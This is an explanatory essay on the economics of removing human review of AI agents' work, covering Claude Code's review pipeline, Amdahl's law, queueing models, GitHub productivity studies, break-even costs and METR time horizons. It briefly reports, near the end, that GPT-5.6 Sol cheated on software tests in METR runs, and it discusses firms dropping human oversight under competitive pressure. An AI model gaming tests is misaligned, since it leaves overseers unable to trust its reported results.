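# Will autonomous AI agents replace human review in knowledge work? The economics of taking people out of the loop

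## What a human reviewer does when AI agents do the work

In human review, a person examines a piece of work before anyone releases it or acts on it. Most knowledge work includes some form of review. A partner in a law firm reads the junior lawyer's brief, an editor reads the writer's copy, and a programmer reads a colleague's code before it joins the product. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without anyone prompting it at each step. Agents now produce code, legal drafts and text faster than people can read them. Whether people will keep reviewing this work is an open question, and people disagree about it partly because they have different ideas of what the reviewer was there to do.

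Software is the easiest trade to study because programmers' tools record who proposed a change, who commented on it and who approved it. Formal code review dates to 1976, when Michael Fagan described a staged inspection at IBM, with planning, preparation, a meeting and follow-up. It could take up to three percent of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026). Review today is lighter. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) uses a 2013 definition of modern code review as informal, regular and done through software tools. Programmers review pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for checking before they are merged, or accepted into the shared code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The author opens a pull request, and either the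 author or a tool picks the reviewers. They comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the result.

### One code change, from request to release

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, whose Claude models write about 90 percent of the agent's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes the team's working method in some detail. Suppose an engineer on this team wants to reword a confusing error message.

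An engineer sets the goal by describing the desired change to Claude, from a laptop or in the chat program Slack. The team also tries to give Claude a way to check its work, such as a test it can run or a picture of the intended design. Whoever provides that check has already decided much of what will count as finished.

A person can approve or refuse an agent's individual steps while it works. Early users of Claude Code did this constantly. In a conversation that the programmer Simon Willison published on his blog, a member of the Claude Code team remembers reading permission prompts in the days of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, and finds it odd how quickly everyone forgot them. An automatic mode now makes most of these decisions.

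The next steps involve no people. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the changed lines without the first agent's working history. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each suspected bug, and a separate pass checks for security problems. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge.

A classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, then sets the number of human approvals at none, one or two. A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, gives examples of each. Documentation, wording and features for internal use need no human approval if the automated checks pass. Ordinary product changes and changes to delicate parts such as the automatic updater need one, and the riskiest code needs two. The reworded error message would probably go through without a reviewer, though a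 second classifier can trigger human review even when the risk level does not require it.

Reviewers who do read the work increasingly focus on higher-level concerns, such as design and intent, rather than slips. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered the question about changes in their own reviewing, 71 percent said it had moved towards these higher-level concerns, and 14 percent disagreed.

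Taking responsibility for work is separate from reading it, though one click often stands for both. GitHub, the code-hosting site, tells programmers that they are responsible for any code they commit, whether or not an AI system wrote it. The Claude Code team's motto is "You land it, you own it". But people can be responsible for a change without understanding it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49 percent said they now more often meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change, while 26 percent said less often. One interviewee described asking an author why the code looked as it did and being told that the AI had done it and the author had left it that way.

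People do the last check after the merge. New behaviour usually goes first to Anthropic's employees, behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release), and then to the public in stages. The author and an on-call colleague watch for problems, and can turn off the flag or revert the change (remove it from the code).

Wang reports that between June and September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. These are the company's own figures, and a team reverts only the changes whose faults somebody notices. Still, they are what one would hope to see from a team that had moved most of the reading to machines and was monitoring the consequences.

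### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when they approve each output, and *on the loop* when they monitor the work and can step in. People are *out of the loop* when no one does either while the work runs. Human oversight is a broader term for people's ability to monitor, correct and stop a system, whether or not they read each output.

In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* (2026), Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the services company Cognizant, distinguishes the first two by how the company's internal agents work in practice. Some cannot complete a transaction until a person signs off. Others act by themselves and bring in a person when something looks out of scope. Passing only the uncertain or high-stakes cases to a person is called escalation. In many cases at Cognizant, another agent decides when to escalate, so the human on the loop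 sees the cases an AI system has selected.

In general use, "human in the loop" has a looser meaning. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) found technology executives using it for someone who directs an assistant, someone who takes over at sensitive moments such as payment, and someone who audits the finished work. Vivek Haldar, who writes about automation, calls the phrase a cop-out and asks what the person is approving. It could be the final result, the steps the agent took, its interpretation of the goal, or the evidence it chose to trust. The question matters for code because a reviewer who reads only the changed lines approves the result but may know nothing about how the agent reached it.

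The labels also fit individual stages better than whole systems. With the reworded error message, people are out of the loop when the change is merged and on the loop once it is in use, so none of the three terms fully describes the pipeline.

### What review is for

Newman and colleagues list the goals of code review as finding defects, improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping a team aware of its members' changes, and sharing ownership. *Code Review as Decision-Making* has a longer list that includes recording the reasons for a change and assessing teams. Most of these goals fall under finding errors, spreading knowledge, and establishing who is responsible.

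The official reason for code review is to find errors, but that may not be what reviewers do most. Monperrus points to research at Microsoft in which most review comments were style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent. Another group there concluded that reviews mostly miss deep faults in logic, and that their value lies in shared knowledge and easier maintenance. A colleague who approves a change also vouches for it, along with the person who wrote it. People mention this function of review least, but *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) includes a sense of mutual responsibility among the things practitioners expect from code review.

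A team can keep one of these functions and lose another. In April 2026, a developer wrote in Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* about a client team where an AI tool's approval had become enough to merge code. The tool still checked for errors, but the developer was sad to lose the learning that came from reading pull requests, which had been a way to get to know unfamiliar parts of the system and to practise putting technical preferences into words.

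Review at Anthropic splits in much the same way. Wang says review has two jobs, finding problems before release and building a shared understanding of the code. The automated layers mainly do the first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, explains in *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that engineers with a question about the code now ask Claude before they look for the author.

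Monperrus thinks an agent's explanation is better than having read the code, because an agent can explain any change on demand, while a busy senior engineer leaves a rushed comment. He concedes a real risk to the informal conversations in which a team passes on unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and organised mentoring to compensate. The survey by Newman and colleagues gives him mixed support. In it, 62 percent of respondents agreed that review now feels less like a chance to mentor, and 19 percent disagreed. They split 43 to 38 percent on whether review had become less useful for keeping up an understanding of the codebase, which is too close to call. These are self-reports from one company, so they record what reviewers feel they are losing but don't measure how much knowledge has been lost. One interviewee who had built a review agent was reluctant to let it run unattended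 because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

Responsibility is the easiest part of a reviewer's job to separate from the others. A firm can make an engineer answerable for code the engineer has never read just by saying so. That may not be fair, and it may not make anyone more careful.

### The order in which people withdraw

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how far AI systems have taken over AI development and forecasts which parts of the work people will give up, and when. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely and only review it once AI-written code is as good as human-written code. Many of its staff thought the two were already about equal, and Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. If people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, review slows everything else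 down, which Anthropic says has begun to happen. For now, people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

On this account, people hand over writing first, then reviewing, and the choice of goals last. The middle step is partly an inference, because the essay does not say outright that people will leave review once it becomes a bottleneck. Anthropic's own conduct makes the inference reasonable. In March 2026 it launched an automated reviewer and told customers it would not approve pull requests, since "that's still a human call", as ITPro's *Anthropic says 'code review has become a bottleneck'* reported. By June, Fung was describing a team in which people no longer reviewed everything, only matters that needed their expertise, such as legal risk, security-sensitive code and product taste. In October Wang described merges with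 no human approval. Anthropic is more cautious in what it recommends to customers. In its training course *ai in the pr review loop*, it tells them to require approval from a code owner, a person in charge of that part of the code.

However, in the essay's most extreme scenario, where AI systems design their own successors, Anthropic expects people to move most of their effort towards oversight, validation and verification. People could therefore stop reading line by line and still spend their days checking, at a higher level and with other tools.

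The evidence that goal-setting will be the last task people hand over to agents is fairly thin. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, while people supplied only the problem and the scoring rubric. People set the goal there, but the project doesn't show that a person has to. Anthropic also tested various Claude models on 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another Claude judged whether the model's proposal was better than the human's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. But these moments were chosen because the human had room for improvement. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of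 the time. Choosing a next step is also a smaller decision than choosing a goal. A cautious reading is that people still choose better when they are working well, and that nobody knows how long this will last.

### Three tests of replacement

Because a person can be involved at many points in the work, "AI has replaced human review" can mean several things, some of which may be true while others are false. Three tests make the claim specific enough to check.

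*The reading test* measures the share of outputs that no person reads before release. This is closest to what most people mean by taking people out of the loop. Some organisations set the share by rule. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review of code. They also cite guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, and OWASP, a software security organisation, which require human review of every pull request. Elsewhere the share is hard to measure. Counting approvals is unreliable because people approve things they have not read, and an author may have closely read a change that nobody else approved.

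*The stopping test* examines whether a person can still halt the system or undo what it has done. That person needs a working switch and permission to use it. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, told TechTarget that many firms withhold this permission, and that nobody will press the red button if they will be penalized for it. How quickly the work can be undone also matters. A team can withdraw a faulty release within minutes, but it can't take back bad advice once a client has heard it.

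*The answering test* concerns who is accountable for a failure. Monperrus wants to end mandatory human review but would keep human approval for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. By this test, AI agents have fully replaced human review when no individual is accountable for a particular output and the consequences of a failure fall on the firm that ran the agent, the vendor that sold it, or whoever was harmed.

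Suppose the engineer who landed the reworded error message never looked at the changed lines. Anthropic's employees may have used the new version before customers got it, but using a program does not involve reading its code. In that case, AI systems have replaced the human reviewer on the reading test, but not on the stopping test, because the author or the on-call engineer can revert the change. They have not replaced the reviewer on the answering test either, because by the team's own motto the engineer who landed the change owns it.

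## How a human step limits a fast pipeline

When an agent takes over the writing, a person still spends about as many hours checking, so checking becomes a larger share of the job. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the same limit in computers. Speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part took, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes time T, and a new tool makes one step of it s times faster. That step used to take up a fraction p of the time. It now takes pT/s, while the rest of the job still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

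speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p) without ever passing it.

In a ten-hour job with eight hours of writing and two of review, p is 0.8. An agent that writes ten times faster than a person cuts the eight hours to 48 minutes. Review still takes two hours, so the whole job takes 2.8 hours and is about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if the writing took no time, the job would still take two hours and be only five times faster.

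In the same example, the agent also makes the check more tempting to drop. Before the agent arrived, dropping review would have cut the job from ten hours to eight, or by 20 percent. With the agent, it cuts the job from 2.8 hours to 0.8, or by 71 percent, although the reviewer works as fast as before. Speeding up review also becomes a better investment than speeding up the agent. Using an agent that writes a hundred times faster than a person, rather than ten, raises the overall speedup from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping the slower agent and halving the review time raises it to 5.6.

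All this assumes that review still takes two hours, which may be optimistic. The blogger evnm points out in *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* that language models write both code and bugs quickly. Each bug can send a change through the cycle again. If reviewing the agent's work took three hours, the speedup would fall from 3.6 to 2.6.

In June 2026 Anthropic described its own review bottleneck as a case of Amdahl's law. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Since these lines had been merged, review had slowed merging but not held it anywhere near the 2024 rate. The company also had far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than it could pursue, and faster code review would not help with that.

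### Why waiting times grow faster than the workload

Amdahl's law covers a single job and assumes the reviewer is free as soon as the draft is ready. In practice, other drafts are often waiting, and the delay depends on how close the reviewer is to full capacity.

The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer, who takes items in the order they come. Items arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a day. Some take longer to review than others, but the reviewer can clear μ a day on average. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time between submission and the end of review is 1/(μ − λ) days. For a reviewer who can clear 10 items a day, this gives:

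| Arrivals per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean number of items waiting or under review | Mean time from submission to end of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.2 days |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 days |
| 10 or more | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The review takes a tenth of a day on average in every row, and the rest is waiting caused by the randomness. On a quiet morning the reviewer runs out of things to read, but can't save the spare hour for the afternoon, when six changes arrive together. A reviewer who is busy half the time soon clears that backlog, but one who is busy 99 percent of the time has so little spare time that the next burst arrives before the last one is cleared.

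A team with short review delays can therefore still run into trouble when its output grows. Suppose it submits five changes a day to this reviewer, with a delay of 0.2 days. It then doubles its output with agents, much as the Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests in a few months. At that rate, the review backlog never stabilizes.

These are long-run averages, and real teams would rarely reach the worst of them. Starting from an empty queue, a team at 9.9 arrivals a day would need years to reach the ten-day average. Well before then, authors would hold work back or ask a friend for a quick approval, and the reviewer would start to skim. The model is more useful for estimating when delays start to build than for predicting how long anybody will wait.

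A team under this pressure can add reviewers, review faster, submit less or stop reviewing. Adding a reviewer works well at first. With 9.9 arrivals a day, a second reviewer who works at the same speed and shares the queue cuts the mean time from ten days to about 0.13. The people who used to do the writing can become reviewers. If everyone who worked on the ten-hour jobs did nothing but review, they could get through five times as many jobs as before, which is Amdahl's limit again. The firm would have to hire more people to go beyond that.

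If the original reviewer could check 12 items a day instead of 10 without reading less carefully, the mean time would fall to about half a day. Limiting submissions to nine a day would bring it down to one day but leave some of the agents' capacity unused. Stopping review would remove the wait, but whether that saves money depends on how much the checks and the missed errors cost.

A team can exempt some changes from human review and keep it for the rest. The Claude Code team's classifier lets low-risk changes through without a human approval, which shortens the queue for the others. If a reviewer clears ten changes a day and 9.9 arrive, exempting one in ten cuts the mean time to get through review from ten days to about 0.9 for the rest. Because a small exemption removes most of the delay, congestion alone is a poor argument for abolishing human review, though it is a better one for exempting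 more work as output grows. At 100 submissions a day, the same reviewer can keep up only if more than 90 go through unread.

### From code written to software released

Code goes through many steps before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains after each step. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with Microsoft's internal data on who used its tools. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

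The developers chose when to adopt a tool, so the economists needed a comparison group. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because a developer who appears not to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared how much each developer's weekly output had changed from that person's earlier average. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimentation had faded.

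The table gives the percentage increases Demirer and colleagues estimated for each tool. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
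| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

Adding the effects of the three tools gives the paper's headline figures. Commits rose by about 180 percent and releases by about 30 percent.

The 180 percent and 30 percent figures are not quite comparable, because only the first includes the work of autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, the figures are about 145 percent and 30 percent, which is still a large gap. The percentages are also averages over people, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100 percent increase. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active, so total work grew by less than the average suggests. Demirer and colleagues still find a gap between commits and releases when they estimate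 it separately for developers with different levels of earlier activity.

People may also adopt new tools just as they get busy. To check this, the economists ran the same analysis on developers who had adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Their commits settled about 23 percent higher. Even if that whole increase came from people being busy rather than from the tool being useful, it would explain only a small part of the 109 percent increase for interactive agents.

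To account for the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and fresh effort, which at the later stages comes mostly from people. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one of these can stand in for the other. Above one, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce human effort. At zero, each stage needs the two in fixed proportions. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

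[θA^r + (1 − θ)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output. When σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. The estimates from the autocomplete data are 0.25 for σ and 0.75 for θ. With that θ, an unlimited supply of code would quadruple the next stage's output under Amdahl's law, but with σ at 0.25 it raises that output by at most 59 percent.

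That number needs some caution because the calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas a sensible team would first try using the time saved on writing for reviewing. The fit also rests on only five data points, all from autocomplete. It predicts only about a third of the increase in commits and pull requests that followed the adoption of interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help directly with the later stages. If so, the limit may loosen as the tools improve.

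### How much of the loss is due to review

The GitHub study did not time any reviews. The human effort in its model includes coordination and design decisions as well as checking, so the 0.25 is not an estimate of the effort that review alone takes. Still, the place where the gains disappear gives some indication of that effort.

The study counts pull requests when they are opened, before anyone reviews them. With autocomplete, pull requests rose by 11 percent and releases by 10, so almost all of the loss came before review. With interactive agents, pull requests rose by 65 percent but releases by only 20, and among Claude Code users the gap was wider, at 146 percent against 29. Once agents arrived, something after the pull request began to hold work back, as one would expect if reviewers could not keep up.

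But other explanations fit too. A project that releases once a month can put twice as many changes into each version without releasing more often. A developer working alone on a public project may have no reviewer to wait for. Demirer and colleagues also find that, from early 2025, the number of pull requests merged across public GitHub rose well above its earlier trend. If review had been a hard limit, the extra pull requests would have piled up unmerged.

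Some human checking also happens before the pull request, since the user of an interactive agent reads its output as it appears. This reading must cause part of the early loss. Another part may not be a real loss, because agents tend to write wordier code, so counting lines exaggerates how much there was to lose.

Software development also includes work that is neither writing nor reviewing code. evnm lists talking to customers, working out what to build, clicking through the interface by hand, releasing the software safely and waiting for slow automated tests. An engineer who commented on the post reported spending less than ten hours a week in a code editor, and more of that time reading than writing. That leaves under five hours of writing in a 40-hour week, so by Amdahl's law the gain from instant writing is at most about 14 percent. This is one person's estimate, but it puts writing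 at less than an eighth of the week, far below the 80 percent assumed in the ten-hour example.

Amdahl's law applies to dropping review as well. If a feature takes 40 hours of work from first idea to first user, and two of those are review, dropping review saves a firm five percent of the time. The savings are large only when the work involves little besides writing and checking. That may be true of small fixes but is much less likely for a new product.

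Demand sets a further limit. Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in four marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. New Android apps, which had been declining for years, recovered somewhat, while new releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate. The economists could measure use in three of the marketplaces, through downloads for Android and Chrome and ratings for the iPhone. In all three, each month's new releases together got no more use in their first three months than earlier ones had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent.

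The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more attention to give them, and the data don't show which. A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain either possibility, because these apps had already reached the public. If quality is the problem, some of them probably needed more checking. Agents had also been in wide use for barely a year when the data ended, so users may still find the better apps.

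### Wider use of agents without wider profits

Some of the gain may be in software that companies build for themselves, which app stores leave out. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it in-house with coding agents. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the responses came from 97 countries.

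Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Among smaller ones it stayed at about 22 percent. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before.

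This looks like the GitHub result at the scale of a whole company, with large gains for individuals but little improvement in the final result. It is much weaker evidence about bottlenecks, however. The profit question only distinguishes some effect from none, so a company whose gain grew from one percent of its profit to four would be counted the same way in both years. Costs may also have offset some of the benefit, since about a fifth of respondents said the expense of running AI had limited their use of it. And none of the headline results concern review, so a firm could have removed every human check and still report no effect on profit.

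About six percent of respondents attributed at least five percent of their organisation's operating profit to AI and called its impact significant. Tinkoff and colleagues found that these organisations were more likely than others to have redesigned their workflows around AI rather than adding it to existing ones. We would expect this from Amdahl's law, because adding a fast step to an old process leaves every slow step in place. Firms already doing well may also have had more money and patience for the redesign.

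## When skipping human review saves a firm money

Human review pays for itself when the losses it prevents are larger than its cost. It prevents a loss only if the work contains an error and the reviewer catches it. For each output, then, a firm gains from review when

error rate × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of review

The error rate is the share of outputs with a serious mistake, and the catch rate is the share of those mistakes the reviewer finds. The loss avoided is the cost of a mistake after release minus the cost of fixing it before release. The cost of review includes the reviewer's time and the delay.

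Suppose it costs $50 to review an output, the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, and each catch saves the firm $2,000. If one output in ten has an error, review prevents 0.10 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $120 of losses per output, a net gain of $70. If one in fifty has an error, review prevents only $24 of losses, and the firm saves $26 per output by skipping it. Skipping review saves money when the error rate is below about 4.2 percent.

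Delay can greatly raise the break-even error rate. Suppose each day of waiting costs the firm $20. In the previous section, work took ten days to get through a reviewer who was busy 99 percent of the time. That delay would raise the cost of each review to $250 and the break-even error rate to 21 percent. Exempting one change in ten from review cut the wait to 0.9 days, which would bring the break-even rate back below 6 percent.

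The rule also counts only one benefit of review. A firm that values what reviewers learn should count that too, though its value would be hard to estimate.

### Losses that fall on other people

A firm doing this calculation counts only its own losses. Suppose each error costs customers or bystanders $8,000 on top of the firm's $2,000. At a 2 percent error rate, review prevents 0.02 × 0.60 × $10,000 = $120 of losses, more than its $50 cost. But only $24 of that would have fallen on the firm, so it still drops the review. Review is worth its cost to society at any error rate above 0.8 percent, but to the firm only above 4.2 percent. Liability law can narrow this gap by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

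When skipping review saves a firm money and puts no outsider at risk, it is also the right choice for society. At a 2 percent error rate, review would use $50 of skilled time to save $24. As agents make fewer mistakes, skipping review will make sense for more work.

### Cheap agents and competitors

The rule doesn't include the cost of producing the work, so a cheaper agent makes review look expensive without making it less worthwhile. If a person writes a document for $400 and a colleague reviews it for $50, review is 11 percent of the cost. If an agent writes it for $5, review is 91 percent, and a firm that drops review can advertise a price of $5 instead of $55.

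The $5 leaves out the errors. With the same catch rate and a $2,000 loss per error, the full cost per output is:

| Error rate | With review, before errors | With review, including missed errors | Without review, before errors | Without review, including errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $55 | $71 | $5 | $45 |
| 10% | $55 | $135 | $5 | $205 |

At a 2 percent error rate, the first firm to drop review saves $26 on every output. It can keep this as profit or undercut its rivals. Once they drop review too, competition will lower prices and most of the saving will go to customers. At a 10 percent error rate, dropping review costs more than it saves. But if errors take a year to surface, or customers bear them without knowing the cause, the firm that skipped review can still win business on price from a firm whose work costs less once errors are counted.

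Christian Catalini of MIT and two co-authors argue that this is already a motive for some companies. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that they think competitive pressure pushes firms to deploy systems before people have fully checked them, which lets risk build up unnoticed. Catalini also describes a way for careful firms to compete, which he calls "liability as a service". He expects the companies that profit to be those that understand the risks well enough to underwrite them. A firm that promises to cover a customer's losses can charge for the promise, and has a reason to keep any review that prevents losses greater than its cost. This works only if customers believe the firm will be able to pay when losses occur.

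In *We're Screwed If We Don't Stay in the Agentic AI Loop*, Davenport describes a vendor pitching a large financial firm on the "autonomous company", which would need people only occasionally. Davenport agrees that if a company doesn't use agents, its competitors probably will. But he thinks keeping skilled people involved makes the results more accurate and inventive, even if the work is somewhat less efficient.

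There is little evidence of how many firms are dropping human review under this pressure. TechRadar's opinion piece *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* reports that 57 percent of IT leaders expect to remove humans from the loop within a year. However, its author works for a networking technology company and doesn't name the survey, and managers often expect to automate sooner than they do. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) argues, by contrast, that another record for AI autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

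Agents can also cost much more than $5. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to estimate the budget above which a person becomes cheaper than an agent. It had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Review is probably a much smaller share of the cost of hard research than of routine documents.

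### How much checking takes from the saving

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, compares the cost of AI work with and without checking across a wide range of jobs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared a model's finished work with a professional's, with neither labelled.

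Each of the 220 tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average and cost $361 in wages. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, or about four and a half minutes and 76 cents per task. These figures apply only if somebody uses the output without reading it first.

Patwardhan and colleagues then added the checking. An expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, at a cost of $86. If the model's work was not better than the professional's, the professional did the whole task by hand. The expected time is

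T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the professional's time and w is the share of comparisons the model wins. GPT-5 won 39 percent, so T is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The work goes 1.12 times faster than it would without the model, rather than 90 times faster, and the cost saving falls from 474 times to 1.18.

In another version, the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is then (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, which makes the work 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper. The table shows each OpenAI model's speed relative to a professional working alone, so a figure below 1 means that using the model slowed the work down.

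| Model | Share of comparisons won | Unchecked | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

By this formula, a single attempt saves time only if the model wins more than about 28 percent of the time. Otherwise, the expert spends more time reading bad outputs than the good ones save. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and a better model would save more. With GPT-5's speed and an 80 percent win rate, the work would go 2.1 times faster. But by Amdahl's law, even a model that always won could make the work only 3.6 times faster if an expert still spent 109 minutes on each output.

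The 1.12 figure is probably too low for many firms, because it assumes they would throw away usable work. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29 percent were "bad" or "catastrophic". That suggests at most about 18 percent of all GPT-5 outputs were unfit for use, and a firm that redid only those would work about 2.2 times faster. The formula also leaves out review of the professional's own work, which many firms would do anyway.

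Other assumptions favour the model. The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, but the experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. The tasks also came with unusually complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut those instructions to less than half their length.

By the break-even rule, if 18 percent of outputs are unfit and reviewers catch 60 percent of those, an $86 review pays for itself when each catch saves more than about $800. That is over twice what the average task costs to do by hand. Skipping the review may well be sensible for a set of slides that a colleague can send back, but an error in a contract or a diagnosis can easily cost more than $800.

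### How often an unchecked agent fails

The error rate depends heavily on the length of the job, because small errors compound. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and one wrong step spoils the result, the chance of completing an n-step job correctly is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, an agent finishes a ten-step job correctly 90 percent of the time and a hundred-step job 37 percent of the time. In the $50 review example, where review pays above an error rate of 4.2 percent, this agent's work needs review on jobs of five or more steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent per step raises that threshold to 43 steps.

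Real agents sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which the formula doesn't account for. They can also misread the goal at the start and then carry out every step properly.

METR measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times skilled professionals on software tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

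Estimates for later models are much higher and much less certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated, and METR considers none of them reliable.

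A 50 percent horizon measures difficulty by the task length at which half of an agent's runs fail. If a review cost $50 and caught 60 percent of failures at that length, it would save the firm money whenever a catch saved more than $167. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that such a low bar doesn't address reliability at all. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which are far shorter. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

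If Opus 4.5's failures came only from a constant risk at each step, its 80 percent horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The actual horizon was shorter, so the model failed on short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest this is because some short tasks are beyond a model. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm therefore can't assume that it can safely skip review of short work.

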